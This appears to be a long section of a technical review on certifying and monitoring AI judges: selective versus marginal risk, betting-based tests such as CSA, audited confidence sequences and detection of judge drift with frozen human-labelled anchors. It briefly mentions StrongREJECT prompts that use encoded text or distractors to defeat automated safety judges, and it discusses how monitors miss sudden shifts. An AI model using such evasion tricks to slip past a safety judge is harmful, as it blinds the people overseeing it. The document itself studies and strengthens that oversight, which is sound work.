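PAC labelling certifies a dataset because experts could have checked any item in it. The certificate doesn't cover items that arrive later, since experts had no chance to check them. HyPAC covers new items by assuming that they come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Zeng and colleagues consider this assumption safe for annotation, where the calibration set is a random part of the same collection, but they offer no guarantee if the distribution shifts.

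An operator could treat each day's 1,000 items as a new dataset and run PAC labelling every evening. Each day's certificate would hold under any drift, a guarantee that B-PAC's theorems don't provide. But the daily chances of failure add up, as they do when an operator reruns the one-time certificate every night. To keep the total chance of failure at 5% forever, the operator could give day k a share of δ proportional to 1/k². With a 5% error limit, even an error-free batch would then need 69 labels on the first day and 201 on the thirtieth.

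The operator would also need a new batch of labels every day, because yesterday's labels provide no certainty about today's items, and could not release any verdicts until that batch came back. B-PAC releases accepted verdicts immediately and uses all its past labels, but its guarantee on current risk requires a stable stream.

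## Certifying the error rate among accepted answers at every moment

B-PAC and the method of Xu and colleagues limit the marginal risk. When the three-band judge accepts the high and middle bands, its marginal risk is 4.95%, so both methods would certify it under a 5% limit given enough labels. But its selective risk is 5.8%, so an operator who promised 95% agreement on accepted verdicts would break that promise despite the valid certificate.

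In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) explain that marginal risk suits an operator with a fixed limit on total harm, such as 50 wrong verdicts per 1,000 items. Selective risk suits an operator who wants the judge to accept only verdicts that are likely to be right.

The gap between the two risks also appears in tests. *Conformal Selective Acting*, by Khosravi and Huo, applies the method of Xu and colleagues to simulated data with a 10% limit. The marginal risk was 4.2%, but the selective risk was 14.7%. On medical exam questions, the marginal risk was 12.8% and the selective risk was 20.6%.

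### When a stricter threshold is less safe

A stricter threshold never raises the marginal risk, but it can raise the selective risk if some of the judge's most confident verdicts are wrong. For example, if 10 of the 20 most confident verdicts among the 600 in the high band are errors, a threshold that accepts only those 20 has a selective risk of 50%.

| Accepted per 1,000 items | Errors | Selective risk | Marginal risk |
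|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 verdicts | 10 | 50% | 1.0% |
| Whole high band (600) | 12 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| High and middle bands (850) | 49.5 | 5.8% | 4.95% |

If the remaining errors are spread evenly within each band, the selective risk is at most 5% only for thresholds that accept between about 210 and 780 items. Deliberate attacks could produce such a group. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge on StrongREJECT, a set of attempts to get harmful answers from language models. Some prompts use encoded text or distractors designed to defeat automated judges.

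The proof for marginal risk needs no correction for the number of thresholds because a single point separates the safe thresholds from the unsafe ones. Here, thresholds at both ends are unsafe. Testing from the strictest threshold down, as in the one-time certificate, is still valid, but in this example it would stop at the top 20 verdicts and the judge would accept nothing. To get past the bad group, the operator has to test each threshold separately and correct for the number of tests.

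*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) addresses the same problem for a threshold calibrated once. The loss is 1 for an accepted error, 0 for a correct accepted verdict and α for an escalation. A stricter threshold therefore lowers the loss on some items and raises it on others, so standard conformal risk control can fail badly. The paper's correction depends on how far the chosen threshold would move if the operator removed one calibration item. Suppose that removing the most influential of 501 items would move the threshold past three others on average. With α = 5%, the published bound then allows the average loss to exceed α by 1.1 percentage points. That average includes escalated items, so the excess must be divided by the share of items accepted to bound the error rate among accepted answers. At 78% coverage, the excess becomes 1.5 points. The guarantee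 holds on average over calibrations and does not cover later updates.

### A bet that ignores escalated items

Khosravi and Huo's method, CSA, certifies selective risk at every moment. They designed it for a language model that answers questions inside an organisation such as a hospital, where an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. For an abstaining judge, the verdict takes the place of the answer, and the human label takes the place of the automatic check.

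CSA runs one bet for each candidate threshold c. For each item, it computes

X = e − α if the confidence is at least c, and X = 0 otherwise,

where e is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. CSA then multiplies the candidate's wealth by 1 − λX. An item that the candidate would escalate leaves the wealth unchanged, whereas in the marginal version it raises the wealth as much as a correct verdict does.

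This difference determines whether the high and middle bands pass together. Over 1,000 items, the marginal bet gains α 1,000 times and loses 1 for each of the 49.5 errors expected on average, so its net gain before scaling by λ is 50 − 49.5 = 0.5. The selective bet has the same losses but gains α only 850 times, for a net of 42.5 − 49.5 = −7. A small enough marginal bet therefore grows in the long run, while every selective bet shrinks.

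The expected value of X is the probability of acceptance multiplied by the selective risk minus α. If the threshold is unsafe, it is at least zero, so the expected wealth cannot rise. Ville's inequality then applies as it does to the marginal bet, under the same conditions on λ. The operator may retrain the judge or change its confidence score between items, because the argument holds conditional on everything that happened before the current item.

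### The price of many thresholds and restarts

CSA tests 15 thresholds and uses the loosest one that has passed. A Bonferroni correction divides δ among them, so with δ = 5% the required wealth rises from 20 to 300. The published algorithm for a stable stream divides only half of δ, so it requires 600. If the high band's error rate is 2%, the best constant bet reaches a wealth of 600 after about 527 labels, compared with 247 labels for a single threshold. The number of labels grows with the logarithm of the required wealth, so ten times as many thresholds would add only about 190 labels.

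Khosravi and Huo nevertheless assume that the selective risk never falls as the threshold loosens. They rely on isotonic calibration, which merges neighbouring confidence levels until the estimated error rate never rises with confidence. In the example, it would merge the top 20 verdicts with the rest of the high band. This solves the problem for the calibration data, but a new attack could create another group of confidently wrong verdicts. On a stable stream, the Bonferroni correction makes the assumption unnecessary because, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes is safe, whatever the risk at stricter ones.

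Even at a safe threshold, the observed error rate can exceed α by chance. The main theorem therefore bounds it by α plus a slack that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N after N accepted verdicts. This bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − 2δ. In the main experiments, the slack was between 1.2 and 3.0 percentage points.

A certificate can also become outdated, so for changing streams CSA restarts at times fixed in advance. Each restart begins a new epoch, resets every wealth to 1 and withdraws all certificates. Every epoch brings new chances of a false pass, so CSA assigns the j-th epoch a share 6/(π²j²) of δ, and these shares add up to 1.

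| Epoch | Required wealth (15 thresholds, δ = 5%) | Labels to certify the high band with the best bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 490 | 511 |
| 2 | about 2,000 | 625 |
| 10 | about 49,000 | 890 |

Khosravi and Huo recommend epochs of 1,000 to 2,000 items when the stream changes moderately. Those epochs are too short for the three-band judge. An epoch of 1,000 items contains only 600 from the high band, so from the second epoch on, certification would on average take longer than the epoch. With epochs of 2,000 items, people would label everything for about half of the second epoch, and for longer in later ones.

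Restarts also don't protect against a sudden change within an epoch. The proof requires that the loosest safe threshold never becomes stricter before the next restart, or that the operator adds a drift allowance to the limit. If the high band's error rate rose to 8% just after the band passed, CSA would keep accepting answers in that band until the epoch ended.

### How the margin determines the wait

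The time to certification depends mainly on the margin η, the distance between α and the true error rate. Counting only items that the candidate would accept, Khosravi and Huo prove that, with a suitable bet, the expected number of labels is at most

4 × (ln(1/δ′) + 1)/η²,

where δ′ is the share of δ given to that threshold. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the bound. They also prove that every valid test needs a number of labels of order ln(1/δ′)/η², and they call CSA rate-optimal because the two rates match.

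The constants differ so much that, at α = 5%, the upper bound is about 42 times the lower one for small margins. The bet CSA uses in practice is also poorly suited to low limits. It divides the estimated margin by (1 − α)², while the best constant bet divides the true margin by α(1 − α). CSA's bet is therefore about a quarter of the best one at α = 20%, but only a nineteenth at α = 5%. The next table shows the consequences for a 5% limit and a required wealth of 600, assuming CSA has already estimated the margin correctly.

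| True error rate | Labels with the best bet | Labels with CSA's bet | Theorem's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 259 | 3,630 | 18,500 |
| 2% | 527 | 6,490 | 32,900 |
| 3% | 1,310 | 14,700 | 74,000 |
| 4% | 5,680 | 59,000 | 296,000 |

With a human label on every item, the high band would pass in less than a day with the best bet and in about 11 days with CSA's. An operator could replace the divisor without losing validity, since the proof allows any bet fixed in advance and below the cap. At higher limits, CSA's bet is only slightly slower than the best one. In a simulation with a 30% limit, CSA's bet certified thresholds after 337 rounds on average, and the fastest fixed bet took 317.

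### Which labels CSA needs

CSA checks every item, including those on which the model abstains. If it had labels only for accepted items, it could keep testing thresholds at least as strict as the current one, but it could never certify a looser one.

If people labeled only escalated items, CSA could still certify the high band, because people label everything until a threshold passes. After that, high-band items would receive no labels. A looser threshold that also accepts 100 middle-band items has a selective risk of only 3.9%, because the high band's low error rate offsets the middle band's 15%. But the new labels would come only from the middle band, so this threshold would lose wealth and probably never pass. A rise in the high band's error rate would also go undetected until the next restart.

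CSA has a variant for labelling randomly chosen items, which applies inverse probability weighting to X and uses smaller bets. The published proof assumes that the operator fixes the labelling probability before seeing the item. It covers a rule such as "label 10% of everything", but not one that labels all escalated items and 5% of accepted ones, because the labelling probability then depends on the item's confidence.

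Khosravi and Huo do not prove the second case, but the missing step is small. If the random draw depends only on past data and the current item's features, weighting leaves the expected value of X unchanged for each kind of item, and therefore overall. Xu and colleagues use the same step for marginal risk. With the best bet, the high band would need the same 527 labels on average, or about 18 days at 30 audits a day.

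CSA was slower and less reliable with fewer labels in a test on mathematics problems with a 40% error limit. The first threshold passed after 70 items when CSA checked every item and after 705 when it checked a tenth of them. The average final error rate stayed below the limit, but the number of runs with a violation rose from one in 20 to six in 20. The theorem allows a failure probability of 2δ, which is 20% at the δ used in the main experiments, and 20 runs are too few to show that the true violation rate is higher than that.

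Gibbs and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where reviewers check every escalated item and a random sample of those above the threshold, but it does not cover selective risk. The main version of their rule limits the share of all errors that escape review, and another version limits the marginal risk. With a step size of 0.01 and 5% audits, the expected marginal risk over 10,000 items exceeds α by at most 1.2 percentage points. This bound holds for any stream, but only as an average over those items.

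The experiments include a real AI judge with human labels. GPT-5.4 voted eight times on whether each response to a harmful request was safe, and the share of "safe" votes served as the confidence score. On 7,040 responses from SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe responses that escaped review was close to the target. On StrongREJECT, it slightly exceeded the target under two of the three versions of the rule.

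### Tests on repeated questions

Khosravi and Huo tested CSA on eight question sets from medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics. Most of the models were specialized and had about seven billion parameters. When they answered every question, the models' error rates ranged from 5% to 34%. The confidence score was the agreement among five sampled answers. The table gives the share of answers accepted, followed by the error rate among them. The one-time certificate is Learn Then Test, which is similar to Jung and colleagues' procedure.

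| Questions | Limit | CSA | One-time certificate | Adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 20% | 39.4% / 11.4% | 24.3% / 6.9% | 75.2% / 23.2% |
| MedNLI (clinical notes) | 20% | 28.9% / 6.7% | 66.6% / 11.4% | 97.2% / 20.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5% | 71.7% / 2.6% | 9.0% / 0.3% | 99.7% / 4.8% |
| CaseHOLD (court rulings) | 25% | 49.8% / 20.3% | 15.0% / 7.8% | 80.7% / 28.0% |

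CSA usually accepted more answers than the one-time certificate, but on MedNLI it accepted fewer than half as many. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit at some point in every run on all eight sets, but it targets marginal risk, which was 17.4% on MedQA, within the 20% limit. The comparison did not include OnlineSCI, which updates only on accepted answers and would have been a fairer long-run baseline.

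CSA had no recorded violations in 480 streams across all limits, but three features of the test weaken this evidence. In 15 of the 48 combinations of question set and limit, CSA accepted nothing, so those 150 streams could not have failed. Each stream also repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, which kept the error rate stable. Finally, Khosravi and Huo's main measure, this count of violations, ignored the first 500 accepted answers, even though they motivate the method by arguing that an early cluster of errors can breach a contract.

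### Tests on changing models and streams

In five further tests, the team retrained the model on its own correct answers after every 100 questions, using 10,300 new questions in total. CSA accepted between 52% and 91% of the answers at the main limits, with no recorded violations in 100 runs. The highest acceptance rate came from a medical exam set with a 30% limit, where accepting every answer would have led to a 28.5% error rate. CSA accepted nothing on the same set at limits of 20% and 25%.

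The definition of a violation also varied between tests. In the mathematics test, a violation meant exceeding the limit plus the theorem's slack. The team counted no violations, although CSA's running error rate reached 57.7% in at least one run, which would have broken an operator's promise to stay within the 40% limit.

To simulate shifts, Khosravi and Huo reordered the questions in 16 ways, for example by putting easy ones before hard ones. CSA again had no recorded violations, while the one-time certificate failed in four of the 16 orderings and adaptive conformal inference failed in 15. But CSA accepted no answers in nine orderings, which contradicts the paper's claim that it never refuses altogether.

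A judge whose overall error rate μ exceeds the limit α must escalate at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its items, as Kotte (2026) calculates in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* For the three-band judge with a 5% limit, this minimum is 5.5%, but the best threshold escalates 22% because the confidence score doesn't separate errors from correct verdicts perfectly. On MedQA, where the error rate is 31.5%, the minimum at the same limit is 28%. A perfect confidence score would therefore let the model answer most questions, so the 5% limit alone doesn't explain why CSA accepted nothing there.

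Kotte also argues that labels on accepted answers alone cannot guarantee the observed error rate under arbitrary shifts, because an adversary can make the first accepted answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. The argument is correct, but it also applies to a method that receives every label, because that method must still decide before the label arrives. Kotte's own monitor receives every label and has a weaker guarantee. For each threshold, it bounds the average expected error over all past items above that threshold, which can stay low while the latest answers are wrong. When Kotte moved models between datasets whose error rates exceeded the target, adaptive conformal inference missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. The monitor accepted no answers in any of the 16 cases, and it accepted 65 to 97% of answers on streams where the target was achievable.

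## Confidence sequences from judge scores and audited human labels

CSA and the other betting tests establish whether a threshold's error rate is below α, but they don't estimate the rate itself. An operator needs an estimate to compare two judges or to see how close a threshold is to its limit. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAELI, a method that estimates the average of a human-defined quantity, such as the share of a judge's verdicts that humans agree with. Several cheap judges score every item, people label a few items chosen at random, and the method outputs a confidence sequence for the average.

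### Setting the audit probability

When an item arrives, the cheap judges score it first. A model trained on earlier audited labels then predicts the human label from the item and the scores. AAELI separately estimates the uncertainty of that prediction and uses it to set an audit probability π before anyone sees the label.

The operator sets a minimum audit probability for every item and a budget ρ that caps the long-run expected share of items audited. Because the budget applies to the average, AAELI may audit more than a share ρ of the items during a difficult stretch. It computes the audit probabilities that past items would have received and scales them to average ρ. This step needs no labels, because the judges have scored every item. AAELI starts by auditing every item with probability ρ, because the model has no labels to learn from yet. In the experiments, this phase ended after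 30 labels.

### Correcting the judges

Let f be the predicted label, Y the human label, and R a variable that equals 1 if an audit takes place and 0 otherwise. Each item contributes

f + (R/π)(Y − f)

to the estimate. Xu and colleagues use the same correction for predicted losses. Suppose that Y is 1 for an error, the model predicts a 3% error rate in the high band of the three-band judge, the true rate is 2%, and people audit 5% of the items. An unaudited item contributes 0.03, an audited correct verdict −0.57 and an audited error 19.43. These values average exactly 0.02, as they would for any other prediction.

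Bad judges therefore make the interval wider but do not bias the estimate. Before using f, AAELI also replaces it with a + bf, where a and b come from past data. This removes the distortion from judges that are consistently too lenient or use only the middle of the scale.

AAELI builds its confidence sequence by betting against every candidate value of the average. The bets are a mixture chosen in advance, so the operator doesn't have to guess how far each candidate is from the truth. The guarantee holds for finite samples and at all times if the items are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

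### Labels needed in the tests

Gao, Hu and colleagues tested AAELI on simulated data and on three real datasets, each time with a 20% audit budget and δ = 5%. The simulation consisted of 500 runs of 10,000 items each. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot answers, the target was how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the same answer as the human. AllSides contains news articles labelled left, centre or right, which the team coded as 0, 0.5 and 1. Misinfo contains headlines that people marked as real or misinformation. On the real datasets, the cheap judges were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

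The table gives the average number of human labels needed to shrink the interval to a width of 0.10, or roughly five percentage points on either side of the estimate.

| Data | True average | AAELI | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.50 | 620 | 734 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | about 870 | about 1,100 |
| AllSides | 0.52 | 483 | 566 |
| Misinfo | 0.55 | 616 | 742 |

In all four tests, every method's intervals contained the true value throughout the stream in more than 95% of runs. AAELI's advantage grew as the target width shrank. To reach a width of 0.06 on AllSides, AAELI needed 1,032 labels, while the best alternative needed 1,342. On Chatbot Arena, only AAELI reached a width of 0.07 within the budget, after about 1,970 labels.

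Most of AAELI's saving comes from how it builds the interval. In the simulation, when every method audited at the same uniform rate, AAELI still needed 36% fewer labels than prediction-powered inference, a standard method, to reach an interval width of 0.07. Some of that gain comes from better betting. In a separate test where all methods used the same grid of bets, AAELI performed about as well as simpler corrections when the predictions were well calibrated, and better when they were not.

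An interval that stays valid whenever it is checked needs more labels than a one-time interval to reach the same width. A one-time 95% interval for the Chatbot Arena agreement rate would reach a width of 0.10 with about 360 randomly chosen labels and no judge scores, fewer than half the labels AAELI used. In the simulation, AAELI's confidence sequence was 0.054 wide at the end of the stream, while a one-time interval from the same method was 0.034 wide.

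The true averages in these tests all lie between 0.50 and 0.62. An abstaining judge with a 5% error limit has to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 5%, where audited errors are rare and each one strongly affects the estimate. The validity proof covers this case, but the savings in the table may not carry over to it. The real-data streams are also random draws from a fixed collection, so they satisfy the stable-distribution assumption by design.

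### Accepting one confidence band at a time

Gao, Hu and colleagues do not use AAELI to control a threshold, but their intervals could be used to do so. The construction below is based on their method but is not a result from the paper.

The operator divides the confidence scale into B bands and runs a separate confidence sequence for the error rate in each, with failure probability δ/B. The judge decides cases in a band only while the upper limit on that band's error rate is below α. People label everything in the other bands and audit a random share of the judge's decisions. Only the upper limits matter, so the operator can place every bet against candidate error rates that are too high.

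With three bands and δ = 5%, wealth in the betting game has to reach 60 to exclude an error rate. The next table shows the upper limits after one day on which people label everything, assuming errors occur in the expected proportions and the bets are the best possible.

| Band | Labels | Error rate | Upper limit | Decision at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 2% | 4.1% | Accept |
| Middle | 250 | 15% | 22.2% | Escalate |
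| Low | 150 | 35% | 46.5% | Escalate |

The high band's upper limit falls below 5% after about 337 labels, compared with 247 if the operator tested that band alone. With probability at least 95%, all three upper limits stay above their bands' true error rates at all times. When they do, every accepted band has an error rate below α, and so does any mixture of accepted bands. The selective risk then stays below α even if the proportions of the bands change, as long as the error rate within each band stays the same.

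This rule also works when a judge's most confident verdicts are unusually bad. If those verdicts form a separate band, the judge keeps escalating them because of their interval, while accepting the band below. The accepted region may then have a gap, so a list of accepted bands replaces the single threshold.

Narrower bands need more labels and take longer, however. If the operator split the high band into six bands of 100 items a day, each would need about 418 labels. The total would be about 2,500 labels over four days, instead of 337 in little more than half a day.

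The rule is also stricter than a limit on selective risk requires, because it never uses the high band's low error rate to offset errors elsewhere. An operator can recover some of the lost coverage by using a weighted average of the bands' upper limits. After the first day, the judge could accept the high band and about 30 middle-band items a day while keeping this average just under 5%. It must choose the 30 at random, since the middle band's limit applies to the band as a whole. The other 220 are then also a random sample of the band, so their labels serve as audits of the 30. If the error rates were known exactly, the judge could accept 180 middle-band items a day, and the operator would approach that number as the intervals narrowed.

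AAELI's published construction would slow this scheme down because it limits every bet by the lowest audit probability that could ever apply. With a 5% minimum, the high band would need at least 2,780 labels to pass, even while people were labelling everything. As with B-PAC, the bets could safely be larger during that time.

Like the earlier certificates, the upper limits react slowly if a band's error rate rises after acceptance, so the operator still needs a separate test for drift.

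### Choosing between systems with a biased judge

Operators also use judges to choose the best of several systems, such as two versions of a chatbot. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, prove that judge scores alone can't identify the best system, however many scores there are. Suppose system A has an average score of 0.70 and system B 0.65. A is better if the judge is unbiased, but B is better if the judge overrates A by 0.10 and is right about B. The scores are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only them picks the wrong system with probability at least one half in one of the cases.

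Human labels solve the problem only if the operator accounts for how they were selected. For example, people might audit 10% of the answers with high judge scores and 50% of those with low scores.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with high scores | 70%, of which 95% are right | 40%, of which 95% are right |
| Answers with low scores | 30%, of which 20% are right | 60%, of which 55% are right |
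| True success rate | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| Unweighted average of audited answers | 44% | 60% |

The unweighted average puts B 16 points ahead of A, although A is better, and more audits make the operator more certain of the wrong answer. Dividing each observed residual by its audit probability recovers the true rates.

Ao and colleagues build a selection procedure on this correction. It keeps a confidence sequence for each of K systems at failure probability δ/K and focuses its evaluations on the current leader and its strongest challenger. It stops when the leader's lower limit exceeds every other system's upper limit. In simulations where an audit cost 20 times as much as a judge score, auditing more where the judge was less reliable gave a 48% gain over uniform audits. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, an extended version of the paper, reports a test on customer-support tickets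 in which the procedure found the best model in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by 90%.

### Judge errors that depend on the trajectory

A common shortcut is to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct its scores for every system. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines this shortcut for agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions called a trajectory. It cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88% of successful short trajectories but only 18 to 48% of successful long ones. The analysis does not show that length caused the drop, since long trajectories may differ from short ones in other ways.

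The standard correction estimates an agent's success rate as

(share judged successful + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Suppose the judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on the calibration data. A new agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, but its trajectories are longer, and the judge's sensitivity on them is only 60%. The judge then marks 40% of the agent's attempts as successful, and correcting this figure with the calibration values gives a success rate of 43% instead of the true 60%. A majority vote over repeated judge calls does not reliably help, because it makes errors more likely in cases the judge gets wrong more often than right.

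In a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this correction gave biases of up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced the right ranking in 250 runs. Random audits of the agents' own trajectories, combined with weighted residuals, kept the bias below 0.3 points. An abstaining judge can have the same problem. If a new agent produces longer trajectories, the judge's verdicts may be wrong more often at the same confidence, and detecting this requires labels from the new agent's work.

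Ameur and colleagues also set out the conditions for a valid audit. Draws must be random with known, positive probabilities, the rules must be fixed before the label arrives, and the human labels must be correct. For continuous monitoring, the quantity being estimated must also stay constant, which excludes updates to the agent and streams that mix several agents in changing proportions.

Two of their simulations show what can happen when such rules are broken. When they recomputed ordinary 95% intervals after each of 3,000 episodes, every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of streams, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence. In the other simulation, eight equally good systems attempted ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating all the tasks as independent led to at least one false ranking in 18.8% of runs, while treating each repository as a unit reduced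 this to 3.5%. Operators should likewise be careful about treating several items from one conversation or customer as independent.

Auditors who simply look for failures do not meet these conditions, because nobody knows how likely they were to pick each case. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a search can still prove that a system performs below a required level on some sizeable group of inputs, sometimes after only 20 observations. But the search cannot estimate average performance, so its labels should not be used to estimate a band's error rate.

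### Fixed or targeted audits

The argument for targeting is that a label is most useful where it is hardest to predict. Gao, Hu and colleagues arrive at the same rule as Xu and colleagues, with audit probabilities proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the human label given everything known about the item beforehand. Compared with a uniform rate, this rule lowers the variance of each item's contribution by

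Var(σ)/ρ,

provided no audit probability hits its upper or lower limit. The gain is zero if all labels are equally hard to predict.

An operator who could audit 20% of all items would best estimate the three-band judge's overall error rate by auditing 11% of the high band, 29% of the middle band and 39% of the low band. The estimate's variance would be 22% lower than with uniform audits.

*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also supports targeting. It evaluates a language model on a fixed pool of questions, choosing uncertain ones more often and filling in the rest with predicted scores. It reached the desired precision while evaluating 54 to 62% fewer questions than other methods. This reduction combines the benefits of targeting, predicted scores and a different interval, so it does not measure targeting alone.

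Sfyraki and Wang (2026) were more sceptical of targeted audits. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, they examined an earlier method that mixes targeted and uniform audits, and found that its intervals were often narrowest when the audits were almost entirely uniform. They also proved that a rule that learns its audit probability over time converges to the constant rate allowed by the budget.

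This theorem covers only rules that set the audit probability without using the current item. Under such a rule, the variance always falls as the probability rises, and the theorem caps the probability at the budget rate in every round, so the best choice is to stay at the cap. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the gain that Gao, Hu and colleagues derive for rules that do use the item. Sfyraki and Wang's evidence against those rules comes from experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic one, where a targeted rule and the nearly constant one produced intervals of similar width.

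This is probably because the uncertainty has to be learned and the potential gain is often modest. In the AAELI simulation, which deliberately made a fifth of the labels harder to predict, the learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform audits. Auditing where the judges were undecided saved almost no labels, and auditing where they disagreed was worse than auditing uniformly. Judges can disagree about an item on which all people would agree, and a human label for that item adds little. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, uniform audits had a variance 7.7% above the best possible. With a rule learned from a pilot sample, the variance was about the same after 20,000 episodes, at 7.6% above the best possible, and was still 1.8% above it after 500,000.

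For an abstaining judge, the choice matters only within the accepted bands, where a fixed rate in each band is a sensible default. An operator can use past audits to test whether a model predicts the judge's confident errors well enough to justify a more complicated method.

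## Telling a changed judge from a changed system

A certificate from last month applies to the judge, items and reviewers at that time. The judge may have changed since then because its supplier updated the model without notice or a colleague edited the prompt. The stream may now contain harder items. The reviewers may have new guidelines that count some verdicts they used to accept as errors. Any of these changes can raise the error rate in the audits from 2% to 8%, and the audits alone don't show which change caused the increase.

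Each cause needs a different repair. If the judge changed, the operator can restore the old version or calibrate the new one. The human labels in the calibration set are still correct, so the new judge only has to evaluate the same items again. If the items changed, those labels are still correct but describe the wrong population, so people have to label new items. If the human standard changed, the old labels are out of date, and recalibrating on them would fit the threshold to a standard people no longer use.

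Some changes in a system's inputs do no harm. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, applied an income classifier trained in California to other parts of the United States. The inputs shifted by similar amounts in Washington, D.C. and South Dakota, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in D.C. and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An alarm based on inputs alone would respond similarly in both places.

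### Anchors with frozen human labels

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a method for telling whether falling scores from a language-model judge mean a worse product or a stricter judge. A cheap judge scores every item and a strong judge scores a random 30%. For each topic and criterion, the main e-process combines both sets of scores to test whether the average strong-judge score has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level, on a scale from 0 to 1. Six topics and five criteria make 30 tests, so with a 10% limit on false alarms, an alarm requires a wealth of 30/0.1 = 300.

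A second e-process watches the strong judge itself. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside 200 items with human labels, called anchors, and never changes them. After every five ordinary items, the current judge scores one anchor drawn at random. If its score is y and the human label is h, the test uses

g = (y − h + 1)/2,

which is 0.5 when the two agree. The baseline g₀ is the average of g over all anchors under the original judge. It need not be 0.5, since the judge may always have been more generous than people. To test for a stricter judge, each anchor score multiplies the wealth by

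1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where the operator fixes the bet λ in advance. A second bet with the opposite sign tests for a more lenient judge. Five criteria and two directions make ten bets, so this alarm requires a wealth of 10/0.1 = 100.

Suppose g₀ is 0.5 and a new prompt lowers every score by 0.25, so that g falls by 0.125. At the largest permitted bet, λ = 2, each anchor then multiplies the wealth by 1.25. The wealth reaches 100 after 21 anchors, which means 105 ordinary items. In Li's simulation of a noisy shift of this size, the median was 120.

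The value of g depends on the item, its human label and the current judge. The items and labels are frozen, so only a change in the judge can change the average. The anchor process therefore raises a false alarm with probability at most 10%, however much the product deteriorates.

The rule uses the two alarm times and a guard window of W items to decide whether the judge or the system has changed. It returns "judge" if the anchor process alarms first, or within W items after the main process. It returns "system" if the main process alarms and the anchor process does not follow within W items. If both have changed, the rule is meant to return "judge", because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable.

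### Why the anchor process must be faster

A stricter judge lowers both the product's scores and the anchors' scores, so the main process can raise an alarm even though the product is unchanged. If the anchor process lags by more than W items, the verdict wrongly attributes the drop to the product. Li's conclusion presents the 10% limit as a bound on this mistake, but the theorem bounds only the opposite mistake, attributing a drop to the judge when the product has become worse. How often a changed judge is mistaken for a worse product depends on which process raises an alarm first.

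With 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 items, the anchor process needed a median of 420 items to detect the simulated shift. The main process usually detected it sooner, and the shift was wrongly attributed to the product in 48 of 60 runs. This error did not occur in any run with 200 anchors and one anchor score per five items.

The operator can speed up the anchor process by scoring anchors more often, which takes more judge calls, or can widen the guard window, which only delays a "system" verdict. Li tested the window with a real change, a prompt that instructed the same judge to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The HelpSteer2 dataset contains assistant answers with human ratings. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the product was also worse.

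| Guard window | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Correct verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Li kept all settings the same for the TL;DR summaries. The strict prompt lowered scores further there, so the anchor process raised an alarm sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370.

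### Version changes, z-tests and costs

The other real change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose average scores were slightly higher, by at most 0.07 on any criterion. On HelpSteer2, the method returned "judge" in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 items. The paper separately reports 97% detection, which suggests that two of those alarms came before the change. On TL;DR, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. No run attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test of attribution because the main process detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

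Li also tried a z-test on a rolling window of anchor scores, repeated at the 5% level after every new score, which the paper calls the industry default. It raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the TL;DR streams, although each stream contained only 240 anchor scores. The anchor e-process raised false alarms on 3%. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, was calibrated on 60 drift-free streams and then raised false alarms on 8% of HelpSteer2 streams, but it detected the new model version in only 8% of runs.

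The full system costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that, the strong judge's sample for 30 and the anchors for 20. A version with fewer strong-judge calls costs 21% but misses most declines in the product. Even the full system detected only 41 of 60 declines on HelpSteer2, compared with 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

### What frozen labels cannot show

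If reviewers adopt a new standard, the judge's scores on the anchors stay the same, so the anchor process can't detect the change. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. An operator could also use relabelling as a test by giving reviewers some old anchors without the earlier labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones by more than people usually disagree, the standard has changed.

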